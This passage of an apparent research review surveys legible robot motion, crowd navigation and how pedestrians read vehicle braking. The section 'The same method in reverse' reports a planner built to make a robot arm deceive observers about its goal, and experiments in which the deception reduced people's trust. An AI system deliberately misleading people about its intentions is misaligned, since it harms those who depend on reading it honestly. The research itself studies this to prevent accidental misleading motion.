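Some researchers doubt that curved reaches are the clearest. Zhao, Shome and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, sat 30 people in front of a real robot with 15 cups on a table, ten of which served as targets. Each person watched 150 reaches and kept turning a pointer towards the cup the robot seemed to be reaching for. People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand travelled in a straight line while pointing at its target. Curved reaches with a pointing hand came second. The path that changed the arm's joint angles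 least is efficient for the robot's motors, but it was the slowest to read, especially early on, since observers watch the hand.

In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (2018), Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues found that a simulated arm became harder to read when it exaggerated its movement. They had first studied people, asking 14 volunteers to show as clearly as possible, by movement alone, which of two bottles they were about to take. The volunteers took longer over the reach (750 milliseconds instead of 650), opened their hands earlier, and often changed their grip, for instance taking the farther bottle from above. They hardly exaggerated their paths, except in a few awkward layouts. Two people in the pilot phase did exaggerate a good deal, but they already knew the robotics research.

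Both results are more consistent with the optimisation than they seem. In a long row of cups, most targets have neighbours on both sides, so the pushes largely cancel. An optimiser would have bent few of those reaches much, whereas the curved reaches in the experiment followed a fixed design. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the crowded table explains the difference. People saw the simulated arm on a flat screen from a single viewpoint, and it always exaggerated sideways. Kebüde and colleagues name this as a possible cause, and the viewpoint method addresses this situation.

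In their data, people on average watched or forfeited 53% of a plain reach before a correct guess, and 63% of an exaggerated one. When the arm exaggerated its reach and also changed its grip, the figure fell to 49%, and with all four cues they tested it fell to 44%. A detour on its own may look like a mistake, but it looks deliberate when it agrees with what the hand is doing. The original optimisation does not account for this when its cost function covers only the path.

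### Learning the observer and adjusting the expression

Later methods replace parts of the original method, whose weakest part was the hand-written cost function, since five people had given five accounts of how HERB ought to reach. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano's *SLOT-V* (2022) replaces this function with an observer model that a program learns from examples of robot paths, using the same kind of data that researchers collect when they test legibility. In a simulated arm task, the program closely reproduced several hand-written observer models. It also worked with new arrangements and numbers of goals, and needed less data than an earlier technique that infers costs from demonstrations. These tests show that the method can recover an observer model when one exists, but it would need real people's judgements to capture how they read movement.

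Other researchers have replaced the step-by-step optimisation with a diffusion model, a program that has learned from many examples to turn random noise into a plausible path by gradually removing the noise. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained one on curved paths, each labelled on a scale from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (most predictable) to 1 (most legible). A user chooses a label, and the model generates a matching path. Earlier methods mostly produced a single "most legible" path. This model performed as well as a leading earlier diffusion method at the legible end of the scale, and its scores changed smoothly as the label changed.

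*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice between expressive and efficient movement. The program draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves expressively. Otherwise it takes the efficient path. This fits the tea experiment, where legible motion helped only when the cups were close together. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to robots that help a person reach the person's own goal, so that the robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred.

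Both teams used computed scores on simulated tasks to evaluate their diffusion methods, and neither tested its paths on human observers. One score that both teams used adds up the robot's distance from the wrong goal and, like the original legibility score, keeps rising as the path becomes more exaggerated. The training examples keep these models from exaggerating paths as the unlimited optimiser does, but a high score is no evidence that a person would understand the movement.

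### The same method in reverse

A setting for ambiguous motion has an obvious other use. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the observer model and reversed the objective, so that the planner looks for the path that makes the actual goal seem least probable throughout:

$$\min_{\xi}\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

When there are two possible goals, a planner designed to deceive exaggerates its movement towards the wrong one, then turns late. Six volunteers asked to draw deceptive paths for a dot used the same strategy in 67% of cases. With other objectives, the planner either kept both goals equally likely for as long as possible or switched between suggesting one and suggesting the other. In an online comparison with 313 people, exaggerating towards the wrong goal was the most deceptive strategy.

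The deception also worked in videos of a real robot arm. The viewers it fooled reasoned as Csibra and Gergely would predict. They thought the arm was reaching for the bottle on the left, because swinging left would be an inefficient way to reach the one on the right. Even when the arm began to turn, some thought it was only adjusting its angle.

Twelve people then played a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. Their trust in it fell, and they rated it a better opponent. Only seven thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two believed a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because it needed to stretch.

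Repetition gives people some protection against deception. In a six-round version with 51 people online, the decoy strategy fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer by the last, since a robot that always points to the wrong one of two goals reveals the right one. The most effective strategy overall was to deceive in the first round and then choose at random between deceiving and moving legibly, because the legible rounds kept people believing what they saw.

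A movement is therefore good evidence of intent only if the observer has reason to think the mover is trying to be efficient or clear. The early part of a path can't show this, because a planner can use the same model of the observer's reasoning to inform or mislead her. Waiting helps, because a deceptive path must eventually turn towards its real goal, but she may have acted by then. Experience with the robot helps less if people attribute its misleading movements to its mechanics rather than to deception.

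A robot's motion can also mislead people when no one intended it to. In the tea experiment, one person said that the robot had "tricked me", although it had only followed a randomly generated path. Dragan and colleagues point out that the mathematics of deception can help prevent this, because a robot that can compute how misleading a path would be can reject it before moving.

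## Robots and walkers passing each other

In most of the experiments so far, the person watching the robot stayed in one place. When a person and a robot approach each other in a corridor, each has to respond to the other. Suppose both are in the middle, and the person moves to her right to let the robot pass. If the robot steers to its left at the same moment, they are still face to face. Both then correct themselves and meet in the middle again, as most people have done with a stranger.

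The woman and the robot each know where the other is going. She can see that the robot is heading for the far end of the corridor, but she doesn't know on which side it will pass her. The legibility score from the earlier sections doesn't help if its candidate goals are the two ends of the corridor. The most legible path is then the straight one, as in the earlier example with a second goal behind the start, and here it runs directly at her. If the candidates are "pass on the left" and "pass on the right", the straight path fits both equally well, so she can't tell from it which side the robot will take.

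Habit gives people some help in passing each other. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, found that walkers prefer one side when they avoid each other, and that their adjustments to each other strengthen the preference.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can predict people's movements well and still get stuck among them. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

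A conventional planner first predicts where each person will go and then looks for a path through the space that remains. But a walker could be in many places a few seconds from now, so the area the robot has to avoid may fill the whole corridor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict individuals more precisely. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect prediction would not solve the problem. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths cover more of the floor, and the penalty the planner assigns to the robot's best path rises without limit.

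Two people can be enough to block a robot's way. Suppose they walk side by side down a corridor two metres wide. Each is 50 cm wide, with 30 cm between them and 35 cm between each of them and the nearest wall. Half the corridor's width is free, but a robot 50 cm wide doesn't fit through any of the three gaps. If both people moved a little towards one wall, the robot could pass easily. They would probably do this for another person, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed doesn't allow for it. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, a robot that did not account for cooperation hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

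The planner could instead assume that everyone will give way to the robot, but Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He treats the robot as one more walker and predicts all the paths together:

$$P(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\,P(f_R)\,P(f_1)\cdots P(f_n)$$

Here $f_R$ is the robot's path, $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the paths of the people, and each $P(f)$ on the right is the probability of one path considered alone, given the movements so far. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The function $\psi$ makes a combination of paths less probable if any two walkers come close to each other. For every pair at every moment, it multiplies the probability by

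$$1-\alpha e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ the strength of the effect. With $\alpha=0.99$, this factor is 0.01 if they are in the same spot, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at three times $h$. The planner finds the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own part of it. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, the combinations in which she moves over become less probable, and the robot goes around her.

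Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's path separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A third planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. These runs are strong evidence that a robot in a crowd needs a model of cooperation. But the model only predicts that people will make room, and includes nothing to show them which side the robot will take.

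### Social Momentum

*Social Momentum* (Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, 2018) presents a planner designed to show people how a robot intends to avoid them. The planner estimates from people's recent movements how they intend to avoid the robot, then chooses a movement that reinforces what they seem to expect.

The method relies on angular momentum, the physical quantity that describes how strongly bodies are turning around a point. For a robot and a walker, each given a mass of one unit, the angular momentum around the point midway between them is

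$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta x\,\Delta v_y-\Delta y\,\Delta v_x\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the walker's position relative to the robot, and $\Delta v_x$ and $\Delta v_y$ are her velocity relative to it. The sign of $L$ shows the side on which they are going to pass, and its size shows how clear the choice is. Suppose they are five metres apart and exactly head-on, with $x$ running across the corridor and $y$ along it.

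| Sideways movement, at 0.1 m/s | $L$ |
|---|---|
| Neither moves sideways | 0 |
| The robot moves to its right | 0.25 |
| Each moves to its own right | 0.50 |
| The robot moves to its right and the walker to her left | 0 |

In the last row, both are moving sideways toward the same wall, as in the awkward dance at the start of this section. $L$ is zero because they are no closer to agreeing on a side. Once they are in separate lanes, their forward speeds also contribute to $L$, so it stays well away from zero even if neither swerves again.

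Pranav Goyal, Andrew Stratton and Christoforos Mavrogiannis used a version of this planner in the two hallway studies reported in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Twenty times a second, the program projects the walker's path from her current velocity and generates 250 possible robot movements for the next three seconds. It scores them for safety and progress, with a bonus for larger angular momentum as long as the passing side stays the same. The robot follows the highest-scoring movement until the next update. If the walker drifts to her right, the bonus raises the scores of movements to the robot's right, which make the passing side clearer to her.

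With several walkers, the planner needs to track each encounter. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025) uses the "winding number", which is the total change in the direction from one agent to the other, as a fraction of a full turn. This direction rotates by about half a turn during a complete pass, so the number moves from zero towards +½ or −½. Its sign shows which side the agents pass on, and its size shows how far the pass has progressed. A learned planner sets a target winding number and a weight for each neighbour, and a conventional controller finds a safe movement to match.

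### Committing to a side

If the robot and the walker are exactly head-on, the angular momentum is zero and there is no side to reinforce. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed their controller so that the robot must choose a side even then. It uses a number $z$, which they call the robot's opinion. A positive $z$ favours passing on the left, a negative one favours the right, and zero means neither. The opinion changes at the rate

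$$\dot z=-d\,z+u\tanh(\alpha z+\gamma\hat z_h+b)$$

The term $-dz$ pulls the opinion back toward zero. The other term pushes it to one side, depending on the current opinion, the walker's heading ($\hat z_h$) and any built-in bias ($b$), with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ as weights. The $\tanh$ function limits the push because its value stays between −1 and 1. The multiplier $u$, called attention, grows as the walker approaches.

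When she walks straight at an unbiased robot, $\hat z_h$ and $b$ are both zero. For a slight leaning to one side, the equation is then approximately

$$\dot z\approx(\alpha u-d)\,z$$

The leaning fades if the attention $u$ is below $d/\alpha$ and grows if $u$ is above it. In the team's head-on trials, $d$ was 0.5 and $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the critical value was 5. A slight leaning shrinks by about a tenth each second when $u$ is 4, and grows by about a tenth each second when $u$ is 6. Above the critical value, any small disturbance tips the robot's opinion to the left or right, where it settles. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its graph. The robot then turns away from its direct route by up to a set angle, and its opinion fades once it has passed the walker.

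The researchers ran 90 trials in which a robot moving at 0.7 m/s met a person walking at about 1.1 m/s. They asked the person to walk straight, bear left or bear right, and biased the robot to the left, to the right or not at all. The unbiased robot always chose a side, and when the person walked straight at it, it went left about as often as right. When the robot's bias conflicted with the person's direction, it first moved toward the side it was biased to but soon switched.

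A maximum turn of 45 degrees instead of 30 made the robot's path at least 4% longer on average, but generally kept it further from the person. The robot came closest to people who walked straight ahead without trying to avoid it. The mathematical guarantee covers only the choice of a side, and Cathcart and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might not get out of the way if the maximum turn is too small.

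With these settings, the attention would pass the critical value when the walker was about 9.4 metres away. The robot and the walker started only 6.1 metres apart, so the robot began choosing almost immediately. The trials show that such a robot can adapt to people, but they don't show whether people understand it any sooner, because the researchers had told them which way to walk.

### Five controllers in a hallway

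Goyal and his colleagues compared ways of showing intent with people who were free to respond. They built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers and recruited 45 people from a university. Participants played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot always came the other way at up to 0.33 m/s. Each person made six crossings with each of five controllers, in varying order:

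- The *destination* controller made it as clear as possible which end of the corridor the robot was heading for.
- The *fixed-side* controller showed a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random.
- The *adaptive-side* controller showed the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
- *Social Momentum* reinforced the side that was emerging from both their movements.
- The *plain* controller only avoided collisions and made progress.

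People walked most smoothly, as measured by their average acceleration, with the three controllers that showed a passing side. Their acceleration was significantly lower with each of these than with the plain or the destination controller, and it was highest with the destination controller. How much people turned did not differ significantly between controllers.

The table gives average ratings on nine-point scales and two measures the team calculated afterwards. "Clear pass" is how long before their closest point the robot and the person settled on courses that would take them past each other at least 80 cm apart. "Robot's share" is the part of the avoidance that came from the robot's changes of velocity.

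| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Clear pass | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Plain | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

The person and the robot approached each other at a combined speed of about 1.4 m/s. At that speed, they had established a clear pass while still about 2.3 metres apart with Social Momentum, compared with 40 cm with the plain controller. Participants rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller as significantly more competent than the other three. Participants complained that the destination controller "ignored my location" and that the fixed-side one didn't adapt to how they walked.

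Yet how quickly and accurately people said they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly across the controllers. This question came closest to measuring legibility. Its wording may explain the result, since everyone in a corridor knows where the robot is going. But people may also have walked more smoothly simply because the robot got out of their way, whether or not they understood it sooner. The clear-pass times can't distinguish between these explanations, because a robot that steers aside creates clearance even if the walker doesn't notice.

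Goyal and colleagues argue that early signalling matters in itself, and cite the fixed-side controller as evidence. Across the whole study, 69% of encounters ended on the same side, so people did have a convention. The fixed-side robot went against it about half the time, yet people still walked more smoothly with it than with the plain robot. Following the convention therefore can't explain the benefit, but extra room could, because the fixed-side robot also left the middle of the corridor. To find out whether people understood the robot's signal or just had more room, researchers would have to interrupt the encounter and ask people which side they expected the robot to take.

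The participants were 22 years old on average and fairly familiar with robots. The robot moved at less than a third of their walking speed, which gave them time to walk around it, and even with Social Momentum they did more than three-quarters of the avoiding. They met the robot one at a time, so the study did not test crowds. The researchers tuned each controller separately, and one of them had helped invent the method that did best. These limitations cast little doubt on the destination controller's poor result, which follows from the geometry of a corridor, but the ranking of the other controllers is less certain.

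### Distracted walkers

In the second study, 45 other people, also young (24 on average), did the same task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. Each encountered Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the plain one. They reported about twice as much mental demand as the first group and walked more slowly, at 0.96 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s.

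Participants' ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly, but they accelerated significantly less with Social Momentum than with the plain controller. They also accelerated less with the adaptive-side controller, though not significantly. A clear pass was in place 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds with the plain one.

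The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones. Despite the paper's title, they found no statistical evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller. The advantage of Social Momentum seemed to grow with walking speed, but the overall test for such an effect was not significant.

The benefit probably survived distraction because the robot stays on one side of the corridor once it has moved there, unlike a robot making a detour on the way to a goal. Someone who looks up late misses the early movement that the legibility score values most, but can still see where there is room to pass.

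### Body language, lights, sound and text

A robot could also announce its intent. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing so with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They made 78 short clips of the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten clips and predicted the robot's next action from six options.

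| Signal | Correct predictions | 
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text on the robot | about 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance (17%). Body movement made them about three times as accurate but slightly less confident (4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 4.7 with no signal). With either speech or text, their confidence was above 5.5. Adding a second, matching signal did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone, and differences in trust were not significant.

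The comparison favours words because a display that reads "TURNING LEFT" practically gives the viewer the answer, and the researchers had enlarged it in the videos. In a real corridor, a person may be too far away to read it or may not know the language. The body movements were also quite different from steering to one side. The robot leaned, bowed, crouched or stretched out its arm, while its path stayed the same within each scenario. Cohen and colleagues call these cues implicit, but a bow that serves no practical purpose is an explicit signal in the sense used here. The study therefore shows that words are clearer than gestures, but not how they compare with an early change of path.

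### Passing in a warehouse

Amazon's warehouse workers also preferred explicit signals when researchers asked them. *But where are you going*, by Marlena Fraune and Ross Knepper, combines a focus group of 24 workers, one researcher's shift moving carts, and three studies with 16, 11 and 20 participants. In the last study, workers acted out encounters, and those playing the robot flashed an imaginary turn signal or waved towards the side they would pass on. None of them moved over early to show which side they would take.

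But the workers also recommended that robots drive off-centre in the aisles, so that anyone coming the other way can see at once which side is free. The passing-side controllers provide much the same cue, though the workers thought of it as a rule for where to drive. They wanted to know a robot's destination too, including which aisle it would enter. That is compatible with the hallway results. In a building with many junctions, a worker who knows the robot's destination can tell whether she will have to pass it at all.

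During the researcher's shift, before any robots were present, workers rarely used the voice and hand signals that their training required. The person who could move most easily made way, so someone with empty hands stepped aside for someone with a cart. Workers passed wherever poles and pallets left room and showed very little preference for the right. A robot that always kept to one side would be a poor match for the way they moved.

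Motion could also give workers false confidence. When a robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one participant took this to mean that it could probably stop for a person, although nothing had shown that it could detect people. The workers' requests depended on what they thought a robot could do. In the acted encounters, most of them at first assumed that the robots would be too simple to take people into account, and were content to adjust to the robots. When the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter, the workers asked for the right of way and wanted robots to let them through tight passages first. The studies were small, one researcher coded all the comments, and the workers' suggestions have not been tested on the robots.

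A robot has less time to signal in a warehouse than it had in the laboratory hallway. Workers in the focus group wanted robots to travel at about 1.3 m/s when people were not close by. If a robot meets a walker at that speed, they approach each other at about 2.4 m/s, so the robot must show which side it will pass on from about four metres away to give her the same 1.6 seconds as Social Momentum did. A worker pushing a heavy cart would need more time because she can't stop or swerve as quickly. When workers met each other, they settled the passing side about 3 metres apart in the most cluttered areas and up to 15 metres apart in open ones.

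## What a vehicle's speed, braking and position tell a pedestrian

A pedestrian at the kerb often has to judge a car that is still 40 or 50 metres away and coming almost straight towards her, whereas someone walking in a corridor can watch a robot move aside from a few metres away. At the car's distance, its image barely shifts sideways, so most of what she can learn about its speed and braking comes from the image's size and how quickly it grows.

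### Reading time from a growing image

Let $w$ be the car's width, $Z$ its distance and $v$ its speed. The car fills a visual angle $\theta$, which grows at the rate $\dot\theta$:

$$\theta=2\arctan\frac{w}{2Z},\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{wv}{Z^2+w^2/4}$$

A car 1.8 metres wide, 40 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) fills 2.58 degrees of her view, and its image is growing by 0.64 degrees per second. Dividing the size by the growth rate gives four seconds, which is the car's time to arrival, the distance to the crossing point divided by the present speed. Psychologists call this ratio tau:

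$$\tau=\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta}\approx\frac{Z}{v}$$

The pedestrian doesn't need to know the car's width, distance or speed to use this ratio. The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers use the same ratio to control their braking.

Tau on its own is right only if the car keeps its speed. To tell whether the car will stop, she needs to know how tau is changing. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, and a car braking at a constant rate $D$ loses speed at the rate $D$, so

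$$\dot\tau=\frac{-v\cdot v+ZD}{v^2}=-1+\frac{ZD}{v^2}$$

The car stops in a distance of $v^2/2D$. If that is less than $Z$, then $ZD/v^2$ is more than one half and $\dot\tau$ is above −0.5. The figures for the car at 40 metres and 10 m/s are as follows:

| Braking | $\dot\tau$ | Where the car would stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | It would not stop |
| 1 m/s² | −0.6 | 10 m beyond the pedestrian |
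| 1.25 m/s² | −0.5 | Level with her |
| 2 m/s² | −0.2 | 15 m short of her |

The gap between −1 and −0.2 looks large, but she has to detect it in an image that barely changes. After one second, the car would fill 3.44 degrees of her view if it didn't brake and 3.33 degrees if it braked at 2 m/s². Vision research that Sripada and colleagues summarise suggests that people don't perceive acceleration directly but work it out by comparing an object's speed at different moments, which takes time.

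The formula has another consequence. If a car brakes steadily and stops $s$ metres short of her, then $v^2=2D(Z-s)$, and the braking rate cancels out:

$$\dot\tau=\frac{Z}{2(Z-s)}-1$$

Two cars that stop in the same place therefore produce the same $\dot\tau$ at the same distance once both are braking, even if one brakes gently from far away and the other brakes hard from nearby. If people rely only on $\dot\tau$, it should be equally clear to them that each car is stopping.

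### Early and late braking

Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) compared such cars in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions and estimations*. They define their visual cue by the formula above, with $D$ as a positive number, although they list braking rates as negative. Thirty adults could walk across a virtual lane 4.2 metres wide in a room at the University of Leeds with a street projected on its walls and floor. A car with nobody in it approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting three or six seconds away.

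A car approached each person 36 times, and they crossed whenever they would have in everyday life. In one third of the approaches, the car braked steadily from the moment it appeared. In another third, it kept its speed for 1.5 or 3.4 seconds and then braked more than twice as hard. In both cases it stopped 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. In the remaining third, the car didn't slow at all.

When the car started six seconds away, many people set off almost at once, before any braking could have been clear to them. This happened in 31 to 44 of the 60 trials in each condition, with no significant difference between cars that braked early, late or not at all, so people were apparently judging the gap. They also set off early more often in front of faster cars, which start farther away when the time to arrival is the same. Research on real time gaps also shows that pedestrians tend to accept shorter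 gaps in front of faster cars, probably because they misjudge the time.

The others waited and watched the car. They tended to wait for the late-braking car to stop completely, while more of them stepped out in front of the early-braking car when it was still moving. Tian and colleagues describe this as crossing earlier, but they measured how far away the car was when people set off, because the approaches lasted different lengths of time. When the car started six seconds away at 55 km/h, it stopped after 8.3 seconds if it braked late and after 11.7 seconds if it braked early. At 8.3 seconds, the early-braking car was still 10 metres away and moving at 16 km/h. A pedestrian would have had to step out in front of it then to set off as soon as someone who waited for the late-braking car to stop. Early braking makes people more willing to set off before the car has stopped, but the experiment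 doesn't show that it gets them across the road sooner.

In a second task, the same people watched clips of the approaches that each ended when the car reached a set distance, and said whether it was stopping for them or passing. They recognised yielding more reliably when the car had braked early, even though $\dot\tau$ was nearly the same for both cars at most of those distances. So people can't be relying only on its value at a single moment. Tian and colleagues think that pedestrians add up evidence over time, and an early-braking car gives them more time to do so. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether people use tau at all, and their experiment did not test it against other cues.

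### Slow cars that are not yielding

In the second task, when a car approached at a constant 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% of people said at first that it was stopping for them. From three seconds away, 65% said so. Fewer people made this mistake as the car came closer, and fewer made it with faster cars.

The same bias can look like good judgement. In the late-braking approach at 25 km/h from six seconds away, about 94% of people said after the first piece that the car was stopping. They were right, but they can't have seen it braking, because the piece ended a quarter of a second before the car began to brake.

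The assumption of efficiency from the earlier sections may explain why people trusted the slow car most. A driver with an open road and no wish to stop would normally go faster than 25 km/h, and the most obvious reason for going slowly is to give way to the person at the kerb. People may also have learned to expect the car to stop, because it did so in two thirds of the approaches in the experiment. But that proportion was the same at every speed, so it doesn't explain why they trusted the slow car more than the faster ones.

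This is a problem for designers of cautious AVs, since driving slowly near people is otherwise a sensible precaution. Tian and colleagues advise against constantly approaching pedestrians at low speed, and suggest adding an explicit signal for yielding. If a pedestrian steps out, a slow car can stop in a shorter distance than a fast one, but this helps only if the car has detected her.

### How hard the car brakes

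Because speed is squared in the formula for $\dot\tau$, the same braking from the same distance changes $\dot\tau$ four times as much at 20 km/h as at 40 km/h. Gentle braking of 1.5 m/s² stops a car in about 10 metres from 20 km/h and 41 metres from 40 km/h.

In *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users*, Trommler, Ackermann and Krems showed 62 people online videos of a car approaching at one of two speeds. The car braked at 1.5 m/s², at 3.5 m/s² or not at all, and people were asked to press a button once they had decided whether it was braking. They always took longer to decide at the higher speed, and at that speed they were poor at detecting the gentler braking.

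The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, which assumes that people accumulate noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits, and then decide. The drift rate is the average speed at which the evidence builds up. For gentle braking, it was 1.7 at 20 km/h but −1.4 at 40 km/h. The negative rate means that what people saw tended to lead them to the wrong answer, that the car was not braking. When the car braked at 3.5 m/s² from 40 km/h, the rate was 1.8. These estimates are preliminary, and the team had not yet checked how well the model fitted the data.

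Earlier video experiments by Ackermann and others also found that people often missed gentle braking at 40 km/h. At 20 km/h, however, people reacted faster when the car began to brake later. The experiments measured reaction time from the start of braking, so this need not contradict the Leeds result. People notice braking quickly when the car is close because its image is large. They take longer to notice a car that starts braking far away, but it has also been braking for longer by the time it comes near. The formula for $\dot\tau$ would predict the opposite reaction times, because at a given speed and braking rate $\dot\tau$ rises with distance. Whatever people compute from the car's image, it also has to be large enough for them to see it change.

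*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2019) reports the same limit in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the simulation, 22 people stepped out of an alley and decided whether to cross in front of an approaching car. When the car ended its approach at 15 km/h or less, most of them could tell whether it was speeding up or slowing down. When it ended at 40 km/h, most said its speed was constant, although it had slowed down from 106 km/h in one approach and sped up from 15 km/h in another. Anyone who crossed promptly may have seen only part of the change.

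Harder braking is easier to see, but passengers dislike it and it can hold up the traffic behind. One compromise is to brake firmly at first, when the pedestrian most needs evidence that the car is stopping, and ease off later. In a virtual-reality experiment that Sripada and colleagues describe, people started crossing sooner when the car braked hard and early than when it braked at a constant rate.

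### Stopping farther away

A designer can also change where the car stops. By the formula above, a car 20 metres from the pedestrian has a $\dot\tau$ of −0.43, barely above the limit, if it will stop 2.5 metres short of them, and −0.20 if it will stop 7.5 metres short.

Motional, the driverless-car company, tested this in a virtual city intersection without a zebra crossing or traffic lights, described in *nuReality* (2022). A white van with nobody inside stopped either in the ordinary way, modelled on human drivers at a stop-controlled intersection, or in one of several "expressive" ways. In one scene it stopped five metres farther from the pedestrian. In another it began to brake 10 metres earlier, and its peak braking rate was 10% higher. This follows two of the animators' principles, exaggeration and easing in and out. In two further scenes, one with a human driver, the vehicle seemed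 to slow but drove on.

Choi's *Exaggerated Behavior may Help Make Autonomous Cars Safer for Pedestrians* reports results from 53 volunteers, who wore headsets and pulled a trigger when they would have crossed. They decided sooner when the van eased into its stop or stopped farther away. When it stopped farther away, they also felt safer, more confident and better able to understand its intention. The effective behaviours worked the first time people saw them. Whether there was a driver made no significant difference, and a few people hadn't noticed that the driver's seat was empty.

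Part of the gain from stopping farther away may come from timing. If a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes in the same way but starts five metres sooner, it stops about half a second earlier, so someone who waits for it to stop will also cross earlier. But that wouldn't explain why people felt they understood the van better. Motional tried only one longer distance, so its experiment doesn't show how far away a car can stop before it seems unrelated to the person at the kerb.

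### The dip of the nose

When a car brakes, its weight shifts forward and its nose dips. The woman at the kerb in the first section noticed the dip, which an engineer could exaggerate with active suspension. In Motional's scenes, the front of the van dropped an inch (2.5 cm) as it came to a stop, and the back rose by the same amount.

From 20 metres, a one-inch dip covers only about 0.07 degrees, a seventh of the apparent width of the Moon. The dip came at the end of the stop, when the pedestrian already had better evidence. Choi mentions it among the behaviours tested, but not among those that led to quicker decisions.

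The experiment with hard, early braking also varied the pitch of the car's body. The car stayed level, dipped in proportion to its braking, dipped more than that, or dipped before it began to brake. According to Sripada and colleagues, people generally disliked every version except the proportional one, because they expected the dip to match the braking. An exaggerated dip may still add something to firm early braking, but it is a poor signal on its own, because a dip without enough braking to explain it looks wrong to pedestrians.

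### Moving sideways in the lane

Sripada and colleagues chose sideways movement as a cue because people judge speed and braking badly. The details of their experiment make this cue look less promising than it did in the first section, which reported that moving towards the pedestrian to yield and away to drive on worked better than the reverse.

In the clips, a small car approached at about 40 km/h in a lane five metres wide and moved sideways by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres. Viewers held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. When the car was going to yield, more viewers pressed the key the farther it moved towards them. In the most effective clip, which also showed a turn signal, 42% of viewers were pressing the key at a point when the car was still braking. When the car was not going to yield, its sideways movement had little effect, so moving away did little to warn viewers.

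After people had watched 56 clips, the researchers asked them why the car had sometimes steered to one side. Only about 34% answered correctly, and another 10% thought that the car or its driver had a problem. The 34% probably overstates how many would understand without a hint, because after every clip people had to rate how intuitively the car had signalled whether it would stop. In a pilot study of 630 people that didn't include this rating question, 7% understood the steering, and 23% thought the car was reacting to a pedestrian.

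People's preferences also depended partly on what they had already seen. Of those who had seen the car move towards them to yield, more than 80% preferred it that way. Those who had seen it move away to yield were split roughly in half. Pedestrians don't need to learn what early braking or a more distant stop means, because a car has to slow down to yield. Sideways movement is closer to a convention, so pedestrians would have to learn it from many vehicles that all followed the same rule.

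People also explain strange movements in ways that the designer never considered. In one of Schmidt and colleagues' scenes, a stopped car lurched forward and braked again whenever the pedestrian looked at it or came close to the kerb. Some people thought it was trying to frighten them. Others thought it had not noticed them at first, and one person reported "high trust" because the car had braked as soon as it saw them.

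### Cars that slow down to turn

Viewers of Sripada and colleagues' clips rated a yielding car as more intuitive when its right indicator was flashing, although the indicator came on just as often when the car drove past. The researchers suggest that people mistook the indicator for a sign that the car was about to park at the roadside. When the car with its indicator on didn't yield, it slowed from 40 to 20 km/h as it passed, to imitate a driver about to turn.

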